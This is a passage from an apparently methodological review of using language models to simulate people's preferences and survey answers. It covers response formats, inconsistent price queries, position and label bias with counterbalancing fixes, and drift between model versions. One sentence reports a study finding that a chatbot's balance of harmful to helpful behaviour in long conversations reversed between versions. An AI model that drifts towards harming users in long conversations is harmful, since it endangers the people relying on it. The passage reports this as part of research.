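Small changes sometimes had large effects. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with extensive demographic details and one question at a time. Changing only the temperature gave estimates of −0.18 at 1.5, 0.00 at 0.5 and 0.17 at zero. With 85 simulated people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so some of these differences could be due to chance, although the largest probably is not.

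Configurations that did well on one measure often did badly on another. For example, those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to estimate the correlation between the scales less accurately. An analyst therefore can't assume that a configuration that predicts individuals well will also reproduce relationships in the population.

### How much a small human sample would vary

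Correlations in small groups of real people also vary a lot. To measure this, Cummins randomly split the 85 people into halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, and 95% of the errors were between 0.01 and 0.70. When he used the silicon samples to make the predictions, the median error was 0.26, with a range of 0.01 to 0.73.

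A typical configuration therefore did almost as well as a second group of about 42 real people. Much of its error comes from the small size of the human sample used as the target. But the highest and lowest configurations were 1.18 apart, whereas two halves of the human data rarely differed by more than 0.70. The configurations also all simulated the same 85 people, so the differences between them can't come from recruiting different respondents.

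The most successful configuration in this comparison, GPT-5 nano with high reasoning effort and no demographic information, beat the human half-sample in 89% of the splits where Cummins could test it. The model could not tell respondents apart, so this result does not show whether it could predict an individual's attitudes.

Using human data to choose the best configuration did not solve the problem either. In one half of the sample, Cummins found a configuration with a simulated correlation of 0.169, almost identical to the human value of 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02, compared with a human value of 0.357. With so few people and so many configurations, a close match can easily arise by chance.

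### The same flexibility in a published study

Cummins's second study revisited an influential 2023 paper in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to a survey on the 2016 US election. They gave the model everything recorded about a respondent except one item, such as party identification, and had it predict that item. They then checked whether the simulated data had the same pattern of associations between items as the human data.

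For each pair of items, the researchers calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The final score is the correlation between the human and simulated values of V. Argyle and colleagues' silicon sample scored 0.72. Cummins used 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, which differed in model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt style and amount of information about the respondent.

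Thirteen of the 66 configurations gave too few usable answers, because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. The other 53 scored from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Excluding those three items made all 66 usable, but widened the range to between 0.01 and 0.86. Argyle and colleagues' result was better than most, and someone repeating their study with different but defensible settings could have reached a much less favourable conclusion. A specification curve, which plots the score of every configuration in order, would let readers see this.

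The best settings did not carry over between the two studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it was only at the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the scales. Selecting settings on half of the second study's human sample worked better, probably because each half contained 250 people instead of about 42. The best settings scored 0.877 in that half and 0.804 in the other.

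All of these models are now old. Cummins saw no sign that the newer ones did better, but the newest he tested was GPT-5 mini, so we cannot tell from his results how much the range would shrink with current models.

### Allowing "equal" or "it depends"

The answer format determines what a model can express and affects how robust its answers are. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same answer options in four ways, with or without letters and in two orders. For the larger models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across the four presentations, measured with a variant of kappa, was 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options and 0.27 when the researchers used the probabilities of the first token.

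*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when models don't have to take a side. It examined the models' own values rather than their predictions of a person's. Twenty-four models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two settings. One used abstract questions about which of two values should take priority. The other used 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions that the researchers had linked to particular values. The researchers ranked the values in each setting and correlated the two rankings.

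When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models. The researchers then added "equal" and "depends" as options to the abstract questions, and models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Ranking the values using only the non-neutral answers increased the correlation for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

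One explanation for the increase is that forced choices include many comparisons on which a model has no real preference, and these add noise to the ranking. The later fall occurred because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their rankings depended on the few decisive answers left. Neither correlation shows which format is more accurate, because there is no independent record of what a model values.

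A neutral option doesn't always matter this much. In tests of social bias, which also concerned the models' own preferences, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding one rarely shifted the results by more than five percentage points. When a model did take a side, it split its answers much as it had when it had to choose. The two findings are compatible because the decisive answers can split in the same proportions and still be too few to support a reliable ranking of 16 values.

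A neutral answer about Ana could mean that she would be equally happy with either flight, which puts *w* near $110, or that the description doesn't give enough evidence to tell, which is compatible with a *w* of $20 or $300. Mahajan and colleagues' last option combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide". That was reasonable for questions about abstract values, but a template for inferring preferences should offer indifference and insufficient evidence as separate answers.

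The analyst also has to decide what to do with neutral answers. Suppose a model answers "direct" for 20 of 100 travellers, "one-stop" for 10 and "not enough information" for 70. If the analyst drops the 70, 67% of the rest prefer the direct flight. But that figure describes only the 30 travellers whose descriptions the model treated as informative, and the other 70 could easily be different.

### Two ways to ask for a price

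A template can ask for a dollar amount in several ways. Economists have long faced a similar issue when questioning people. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) distinguishes choice tasks, in which people pick one of two options, from valuation tasks, in which they state the number that would make two options equally good. People's answers to the two can appear inconsistent.

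*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give consistent answers to two types of valuation question. Each prompt contained a short statement of what a user wanted, such as a low fare even if the flight was less convenient. The models were therefore inferring someone else's preferences, though the researchers had invented the users.

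An *item query* asks for the most the user would pay for an item, without showing its price. An *offer-pair query* shows two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer means the user prefers the second item at the listed prices, because its price would have to rise to make them indifferent, and a negative answer means they prefer the first.

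To compare the answers, Ford and colleagues assume that the benefit of buying an item is its value to the user in dollars, *U*, minus its price. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. An item query then estimates *U* directly, and an offer-pair query estimates

[*U*(second item) − second price] − [*U*(first item) − first price]

Suppose a model's answers to the item queries are that Ana would pay at most $420 for the direct flight and $330 for the one-stop flight. The direct flight costs $400, so it would leave her $20 better off. The one-stop flight costs $290, so it would leave her $40 better off. According to these answers, the direct flight is worth $20 less to her after subtracting the price, and she should take the one-stop.

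The analyst then asks an offer-pair query with the one-stop flight first. The model answers that the direct flight could cost $30 more before Ana would be indifferent, which favours the direct flight. The item queries gave −$20 for the same quantity, so the two estimates differ by $50 and imply opposite choices. In terms of *w*, the item queries imply $420 − $330 = $90, while the offer-pair query implies $110 + $30 = $140.

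### Fitting one utility to all the answers

Many systems that learn preferences from a language model assume that a single set of values lies behind its answers. Ford and colleagues test this by finding the best-fitting utility, which is the set of item values that comes closest to reproducing the model's average answers to all the queries. Their global statistic, *T*, measures what remains unexplained:

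*T* = √(average of (mean answer − answer implied by the best-fitting utility)²)

For Ana, there are three answers but only two values to fit. The best fit raises the direct flight's value from $420 to about $437 and lowers the one-stop's from $330 to about $313. Each answer is then about $17 away from what the fitted values imply, so *T* is about $17. The fitted values put *w* at $123 and favour the direct flight. A booking tool that kept only these values would recommend that flight without showing that the item queries had favoured the one-stop.

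*T* would be slightly above zero even for a consistent model, because the average answers contain some random variation. Ford and colleagues therefore simulated 2,000 datasets in which a single utility produced the answers, with as much random variation as in the real data, and refitted the utility to each one. They rejected consistency if fewer than about 0.6% of the simulated values of *T* were as large as the real one. The threshold is strict because they ran nine tests for each model, one for each of three user statements in each of three domains.

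Two local tests are used to find the source of an inconsistency. One, called P2, compares an offer-pair query with two item queries, as in Ana's example. Suppose the analyst makes 15 calls for each query, as Ford and colleagues did, and the answers to each query have a standard deviation of $20. The 95% interval for the $50 difference between the two estimates is then about $32 to $68, which excludes zero. The interval for the offer-pair estimate is entirely positive and the interval for the item-query estimate is entirely negative, so Ana's case also meets the researchers' stricter definition of a supported reversal.

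The other test, P1, uses only offer-pair queries. It compares a direct answer with the sum of the answers along a path through other offers. Suppose there is also a direct flight at 6 a.m. for $340. In the model's answers, this flight could cost $35 more before Ana was indifferent between it and the one-stop, and the $400 flight would have to cost $20 less to match the 6 a.m. flight. The two steps add up to $35 − $20 = $15, but the model's direct comparison of the $400 flight with the one-stop gave $30, so the P1 residual is $15.

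### How inconsistent the models were

Ford and colleagues collected 27,000 answers from six models in July 2026. Five models failed all nine global tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The table shows the average *T* for each model and domain to the nearest dollar and, in brackets, its size relative to the listed prices. Apartment prices are monthly rents, and hotel prices are per night.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
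|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (5%) | $38 (2%) | $109 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2%) | $47 (2%) | $104 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4%) | $52 (2%) | $106 (19%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3%) | $74 (3%) | $128 (23%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (5%) | $142 (6%) | $198 (36%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5%) | $65 (3%) | $247 (45%) |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest *T* for hotels. Its answers varied more between identical calls, which inflates *T* and makes it harder to rule out chance. Counting failed tests would therefore make Qwen look more consistent than it is.

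The hotel figures are much higher than the flight figures, but the two domains are not directly comparable. The hotel test had three items, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000. The flight test had 19 items, so the fitted utility had more values to adjust and could account for more of the disagreement. If the disagreements had no pattern, the difference in the number of items would make *T* only about 1.3 times as large for hotels, so most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the extreme range of ratings and prices.

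Most of the disagreement was between the two types of query. On P2, their results differed statistically significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, with supported reversals in 2% to 12.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.3 70B, these reversals occurred mainly with flights, in five and four of 18 comparisons respectively. GPT-5.5's answers differed significantly in all 18 flight comparisons but reversed the preference in only one. As with paraphrases, a change in the estimate reverses the choice only if the two options are close enough.

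P1 produced fewer reversals, at most four out of 96 for any model, but its errors added up over many small steps. In a separate check with four paths, dividing a path into 16 steps instead of two raised the average error for every model, from 8% of the listed price to 36% for GPT-OSS 120B. An analyst comparing two very different flights should therefore ask about them directly instead of chaining many small comparisons.

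### What an inconsistency means for Ana

If quasi-linear utility describes Ana, her *w* can't be both $90 and $140, so at least one query gave a wrong estimate. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their test can't identify which. Even consistent answers wouldn't show that either was right, since both queries could share an error, *s*.

The assumption of quasi-linear utility may also fail. An item query asks what Ana would pay compared with buying nothing. If she has only $420 to spend, she cannot pay more for any flight, however much she would like to avoid a stop, so the difference between her two maximum prices will understate *w*. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes binding budgets like this one.

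People might fail the same test, and Ford and colleagues suggest giving it to them. As with wording effects, the result would matter for simulating Ana's survey answers, but not for predicting which flight she will book.

An offer-pair query shows both prices, as the booking page does, which is an advantage for predicting a booking, but no one has yet shown that it predicts people's choices better. More calls would not show which type of query predicts better, because the effect of the query type is part of *c*. The analyst can get a third estimate by asking which flight Ana would choose while varying the price of the direct flight, much as Reusens and colleagues varied hotel prices. If the model switches from "direct" to "one-stop" when the price passes $410, the implied *w* is $120. Ford and colleagues did not test whether estimates from such choices agree with those from stated amounts.

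## The order and labels of the options

A prompt about which flight Ana would choose has to list one flight first, and most templates also label each flight with a letter or number. Neither the order nor the labels should affect the prediction. Position bias is a model's tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, and label bias is the same tendency caused by the option's letter or number. Both contribute to *c*, but an analyst can measure them by rearranging the options and can often remove much of their effect.

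If Ana will see the options in a particular order, that order is part of her choice, as is any wording she will see. If the booking site lists the direct flight first, the analyst can say so in the prompt and still vary the order in which the prompt lists the options. The order of the facts about Ana may matter too, but that concerns how the model weighs evidence.

### Telling position from label

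If the template lists "A. direct, B. one-stop", exchanging the flights gives "A. one-stop, B. direct". This moves the direct flight to second place and changes its letter to B, so either change could explain a different answer. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates the two by treating each option as a symbol paired with content, and testing changes to the symbols, the order, or both.

With two flights, there are four possible prompts. The table gives invented results for Ana. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are zero when the model gives both flights the same probability and positive when it gives the direct flight a higher one.

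| Options in the prompt | Probability of "direct" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A. direct, B. one-stop | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| B. direct, A. one-stop | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| A. one-stop, B. direct | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| B. one-stop, A. direct | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The log-odds average 1.09 when the direct flight comes first and −0.11 when it comes second. The effect of first place is half the difference, 0.60. The log-odds average 0.79 when the direct flight has the letter A and 0.19 when it has B, so the effect of the letter A, calculated the same way, is 0.30. An analyst who used only the first and third prompts would find a combined effect of 0.90. If first place raised the log-odds but the letter A lowered them, the same two prompts might show no effect.

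### Which bias is larger

Order mattered more than labels in the most informative recent test. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had GPT-6 Luna play students with invented profiles and choose between two tutors' answers to a question, so the model was inferring someone else's preferences. For each comparison, they used all four combinations of order and label and collected four choices for each combination.

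The model's log-odds before and after the labels were swapped correlated at 0.89 to 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.65 to 0.72 when the display order was swapped. The model favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into 56% to 62%. It favoured the letter A by 0.13 to 0.23, or 53% to 56%. The model favoured the same answer under all four arrangements of labels and order in only 54% to 55% of comparisons.

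Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The model's answers, averaged over the four arrangements, matched theirs 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. So the averaged answers matched each researcher's about as often as the researchers' answers matched each other, although no real students took part.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects in an audit of models' own verdicts. Listing a verdict first made models 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it, and changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. GPT-5 mini was an exception. It favoured the first option by up to 15.8 points when restating its view in an open format, but the last by up to 23.3 points in a yes/no format, where a preference for the word "yes" could also bias answers. Order bias measured in one answer format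 may therefore have a different direction in another.

Labels can also matter more than order. In *LLM Voting* (2024), models voted on a list of 24 projects. GPT-4's votes were fairly consistent when the researchers reversed the list, but changed noticeably when they reversed only the projects' identification numbers. For Llama 2, the ranking after the list was reversed had a correlation of −0.2 with the original. Both models are very old, but the contrast is a good reason to test order and label biases separately.

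### Learning a number instead of an opinion

Training can create these biases. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions with numbered options and answers typical of particular demographic groups. They then tested the models with five templates. One reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers ascending, so each option changed both position and number.

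In most cases, reversing the order of the options also reversed the effect of the training. Models that had seen more answers typical of Democrats gave more such answers with the original order, but fewer with the reversed order. The models had apparently learned to choose particular numbers or positions as well as particular opinions.

On a separate task with two numbered options per question, the trained models chose "1" between 13% and 95% of the time, although it was correct for 51% of the questions. On questions with lettered options, they chose each option at similar rates. The bias therefore seems to come from the numbers, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on past survey answers should shuffle the options in the training data to avoid teaching it the same bias.

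Liu and colleagues also tried the five templates on three instruction-tuned models without the opinion training. With the reversed template, the models gave a different answer from the one they gave with the others on 47% to 51% of questions, depending on the model. Their figures imply that answers under the other four templates differed from each other on only about 26% to 35% of questions. These models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

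### First, last or middle

The direction of position bias can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B make their own choice of the strongest of two or three job candidates, or the best colour for a child's room. They grouped the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality, and compared options within each tier in every order.

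With two options, all three models favoured the first in the higher tiers and the second in the lower tiers, but they switched at different tiers. For colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only in the top tier, GPT-4o-mini in the top two, and Llama 3 8B in the top three. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a reference point from its training data, but say it is unclear how this would explain their results for three options.

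With three options, the models again favoured the first in the higher tiers, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the middle one in some lower tiers. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the third tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the lowest tier. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle option, and in its second tier of colours it split all its choices evenly between the first and last.

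These effects are probably larger than an analyst would usually see, because the researchers chose options that were close in quality. The models are also old. The change of direction still matters for Ana, because a bias measured on attractive flights might reverse when both flights leave at 4 a.m.

### Averaging over both orders

Counterbalancing means asking the same question with the options in each order, equally often. With two flights and letters that always run from A to B, it takes two prompts. Let *d* be the log-odds of "direct" without any effect of order. Suppose that coming first adds a constant *b* to the log-odds of whichever flight is there. This constant includes any advantage of the letter A, which always comes first. Then:

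log-odds with the direct flight first = *d* + *b*

log-odds with the direct flight second = *d* − *b*

The sign of *b* changes because the one-stop flight now has the advantage. Half the sum of the two lines is *d*, and half their difference (first minus second) is *b*.

In Ana's case, the model chooses the direct flight with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so *d* is 0.49 and *b* is 0.90. Converting *d* back to a probability gives 1/(1 + *e*^−0.49), or 0.62.

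Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.60, a small difference here, but one that grows with the bias. If *d* were still 0.49 but *b* were 3, the two probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.08. Their average is 0.52, which almost hides the model's preference for the direct flight, but averaging the log-odds would still give 0.62.

If the probabilities are estimated from repeated calls, the corrected figure also has sampling error. With 100 calls in each order, the 95% interval around 0.62 would be about 0.54 to 0.69. This interval covers only sampling error, not uncertainty about what Ana prefers.

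Log-odds are infinite if every call gives the same answer. Puech and colleagues avoided this by adding half a choice to each option's count, so four choices out of four count as 4.5 against 0.5, a probability of 0.90. With only four calls per prompt, this also makes a preference of 0.92 look the same as one of 0.999.

### Where the correction fails

The derivation assumes that first place is worth the same to both flights. Suppose instead that it adds *b*₁ to the direct flight and *b*₂ to the one-stop flight. The average of the two log-odds is then

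*d* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2

and the second term is an error that counterbalancing leaves behind. Ana's two results show only that *b*₁ and *b*₂ add up to 1.80. If they are 0.20 and 1.60, the true *d* is 1.19 and the probability of "direct" is 0.77. If they are 1.60 and 0.20, *d* is −0.21, the probability is 0.45, and the model favours the one-stop flight. The two prompts cannot distinguish these cases.

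The bias can also vary between comparisons. If *b* had been constant in the tutoring study, swapping the display order would have shifted every comparison's log-odds by the same amount, and the log-odds from the two orders would have correlated almost perfectly. Random variation between calls can't explain much of why the correlation was lower, because the reliability of the sampled choices was 0.99. Averaging therefore removed the model's general bias towards the first answer, but not the disagreements specific to certain comparisons.

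Those disagreements affect some estimates more than others. The four-prompt average had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.96 for a student's overall preferences among tutoring styles, measured over 24 questions, and 0.82 to 0.87 for how the student's preferences on a particular question differed from the overall ones. By analogy, an estimate of how much Ana generally dislikes stops should be more stable than a prediction about one pair of flights.

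Suppose the model gives the direct flight a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second. The two log-odds cancel, and the corrected probability is 0.50. This does not show that Ana is indifferent, because her description may be uninformative or the advantage of coming first may be larger for one flight than for the other. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would also average to 0.50, but with almost no order effect. An analyst should therefore report *b*, or both original probabilities, alongside the corrected one.

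Counterbalancing the order of the options also doesn't remove biases caused by their content. Claude 3 Haiku chose a candidate called Christopher Taylor over one called Andrew Harris in 64% of 128 comparisons, even though the researchers had balanced the order and swapped the résumés between the two names. An airline's name could similarly bias predictions about Ana.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

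An order effect can arise because a model has no preference and always breaks ties in favour of the same position. It can also overturn a preference that the model does have. Yin and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking about each pair in both orders at temperatures of zero and one:

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The model chooses the same option in both orders | It chooses that option more than half the time |
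| Fragile | The choice follows the position | It chooses one option more often than the other overall |
| Indifferent | The choice follows the position | It chooses both equally often overall |

If *b* is constant, the preference is robust when *d* is larger than *b* in magnitude, fragile when it is smaller but not zero, and indifferent when it is zero. In Ana's case, *d* is 0.49 and *b* is 0.90, so the model's preference for the direct flight is fragile. At a temperature of zero, the model would choose whichever flight came first. At a temperature of one, it would choose the direct flight in 60% of calls, averaged over the two orders.

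The higher temperature helps because at temperature zero the answer shows only which option is more probable, not by how much. Token probabilities would give the same information without repeated calls, if the answer is a single token and the model does not reason first.

In the colour experiment, at a temperature of zero, the model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and tier. At a temperature of one, eight of the combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. The other four may be indifferent, but 100 answers per pair could easily miss a 55% preference. Among the résumés, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other despite an order effect.

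*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the opposite view, that models use position to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. It reports that order effects are rarer in larger models, and that averaging over both orders made utilities fitted to models' choices better at predicting held-out choices. The second result is consistent with indifference, but averaging would also improve predictions if the order effect had been hiding weak preferences. The eight colour pairs distinguish these explanations better, because an indifferent model would not keep favouring one colour across both orders. Most fragile preferences are probably weak, though, so the practical difference between the two views may be small.

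All three classes describe the model's answer, so a fragile prediction does not mean that Ana's own preference is weak.

### What remained of survey answers after correction

Correcting for the order of the options can remove most of an apparent finding. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They measured "A-bias" as the probability of choosing the option labelled A, averaged over different orders of the answers, minus the 1/*k* expected from an unbiased model choosing among *k* options. Every model had a substantial A-bias, which remained when they moved the letter A to a random position.

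They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only six of the 25 questions.

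This changed how to interpret earlier work that compared models' survey answers with those of demographic groups. Answers spread almost evenly across the options most resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided, so the resemblance is weak evidence of whose opinions a model has learned.

Part of the move towards a uniform distribution could come from the correction itself. The researchers averaged probabilities, which pulls the result towards an even split when the bias is strong, as Ana's example with *b* = 3 shows. The prompts also didn't describe a respondent. The tutoring study, which did describe its students, found stable differences between them after averaging over order and labels.

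*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), another early study, reversed the answer options for questions on which nearly all of a GPT model's simulated respondents had agreed. Over 99% still said it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. But on a question about a kiss from a movie star, reversing the options led all of them to choose the kiss, a much larger order effect than people typically show. Near-unanimous answers in one order can therefore still reflect position bias.

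### Longer lists

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three options to 24 for four and 720 for six. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 5,000 orders for their longest questions, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

Rotation is cheaper. The analyst moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats until every option has been in every position once, which takes *k* prompts for *k* options. With the $400 direct flight, the one-stop flight and the 6 a.m. direct flight, the three orders are:

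- $400 direct, one-stop, 6 a.m. direct
- one-stop, 6 a.m. direct, $400 direct
- 6 a.m. direct, $400 direct, one-stop

To combine the results, the analyst averages the logarithm of each option's probability over the rotations, exponentiates the averages, and rescales them to sum to one. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's log-probability, every option receives the same total over the rotations and the bias cancels, whether it favors the first, middle or last position. If the labels stay in alphabetical order, each option also has each letter once, so label bias cancels too.

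Rotation does not balance which option follows which. The one-stop flight comes immediately after the $400 flight in two of the three orders above, and immediately before it in none. If the one-stop flight looks cheaper because it follows an expensive one, rotation will leave most of that effect in place. Using all six possible orders would balance how often each option follows another.

Order effects also tend to grow with the length of the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly favoured earlier options as lists got longer. This also happened when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the cause was position rather than a preference for low numbers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed the answer more often when lists were longer, but it tested text classification, which has correct answers, rather than preferences.

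It also found that the order mostly affected the choice among a few leading options. When Qwen3-8B rated 20 options separately, three of them held 99.9% of the probability for 83% of questions in one dataset and 93% in another. This suggests a way to compare 20 flights with less computation. The analyst can have the model rate each flight in its own prompt, then compare the best three in all six orders. This takes 26 prompts containing 38 flight descriptions, whereas rotating the full list takes 20 prompts containing 400. However, separate ratings can disagree with direct comparisons, as Ford and colleagues found for prices, so a good flight might not reach the final three.

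### Estimating the bias once

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes PriDe, a method that reduces the computation further by estimating the bias on a small sample of questions. PriDe treats the probability a model gives to a label as the product of two parts, one for the option's content and one for the label itself, called the label prior.

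The analyst first rotates the options in the sample questions so that every option appears once under every label, then averages the log-probability of each *label* rather than each option. The content of the options contributes equally to every average, so it cancels and leaves the label prior. For each remaining question, the analyst uses a single order, divides each label's probability by its prior, and rescales the results to sum to one.

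Suppose the sample gives a prior of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The model gives Ana's direct flight, labelled A, a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing these by the prior odds of 2 to 1 leaves odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Counterbalancing gave 0.62 because Ana's pair of flights had a *b* of 0.90, while the label prior corresponds to a *b* of 0.69.

For 1,000 travellers choosing among four flights, using every possible order would take 24,000 calls and rotation would take 4,000. PriDe takes 1,150 if the analyst rotates the options for 50 travellers and uses one order for the other 950. With two flights, PriDe saves less, taking 1,050 calls compared with 2,000 for counterbalancing. PriDe also needs token probabilities, which have the drawbacks that Ahnert and colleagues found.

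The saving depends on the bias being similar for every question. The labels normally stay in alphabetical order, so the prior also includes position bias, which the tutoring study suggests varies considerably between comparisons. If the bias changes direction for unattractive options, as it did for résumés and colours, the correction would make those answers worse. The analyst can check by comparing *b* across the 50 sample travellers, and should counterbalance every question if *b* varies widely.

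## Changes of model version

An analyst who keeps the prompt and settings the same can still get a different answer about Ana, because the provider may have changed the model. Suppose the same template gives an average estimate of her *w* of $130 in June and $100 in September, over enough calls to rule out chance. If her description is the same, the drop comes from the model. If the analyst also added her summer bookings to the description, they cannot tell from the two estimates how much of the drop is due to the bookings.

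The system that answers an analyst's requests can change in three ways. The provider may release a model under a new name, and the analyst switches to it. The provider may redirect an existing name, called an alias, to a different model. Or the provider may keep serving the same trained model, called a fixed snapshot, but change the software around it, such as the safety filters or the system that routes requests. The first change is visible because the analyst has to change the name in the request. The other two cause drift, a change over time in the answers obtained under the same model name.

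Most of the evidence comes from models that scored essays or judged policies and moral dilemmas. None of these studies had a model predict a particular person's preferences, so they show that answers change between versions but not how much an estimate of Ana's *w* would change.

### New releases

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

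| Older → newer version | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five changes in the average were larger than chance would plausibly produce, even allowing for the number of tests. The changes went in different directions and did not always bring the models closer to human graders. Nova's average rose from 148 points below the human average to 23 below, while Sonnet's fell from 56 below to 189 below when version 4.6 replaced 4.5.

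The correlations barely changed, because shifting every essay's score equally doesn't affect a correlation. A new version could likewise raise every traveller's estimated *w* by $30. Their ranking would stay the same, but the prediction would switch from the one-stop flight to the direct one for everyone whose estimate had been between $80 and $110.

A change of version can also shift ratings unevenly. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, dated June 2023 to January 2024, to rate how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. The models answered as a man, as a woman or with no stated gender, so the ratings represent simulated group opinions. Between the first two versions, the ratings of claims about abortion changed by 1.25 points when the model answered as a man, but by only 0.11 when it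 answered as a woman. For claims about illegal immigration, the ratings given as a man rose by 0.39 from the first version to the last, while those given as a woman fell by 1.05, so no single correction would undo both changes. Even the ratings of harmless control claims, such as "A circle is round", changed by 0.19 to 0.55.

Neumann and colleagues also compared the simulated gap between men and women with the gap in a small human sample. On abortion, the simulated gap was larger than the human gap by 1.14 points with the June version and by 0.10 with the November version. On illegal immigration, it was 0.56 points larger with the June version and 0.56 points smaller with the November version. A newer release can therefore be more accurate on one question and no more accurate on another. In tests against people's own answers, the newest release scored lower in five of ten product lines.

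Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also found, as cited by Neumann and colleagues, that two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27% of a set of opinion questions. Repeating questions with the same version changed far fewer answers, 2.8% and 7.0% according to figures quoted in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026).

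### Names that point to a different model

Kaplan describes one case involving a model name that the provider can redirect to a different version. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The model version behind a name in a chatbot's menu can also change while the name stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, and repeated the questions twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026.

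Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less beneficial (3.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67) and less contested. It also gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often, although its scores for them changed little overall.

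These differences were statistically significant, but the test treated the days as interchangeable, and neighbouring days could resemble each other for other reasons. Better evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the affected period, when Sonnet 5 again answered "January". That day, its comments returned to their usual length, and it gave its usual ratings of how contested the reforms were. Both measures departed from their usual levels again the next day. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

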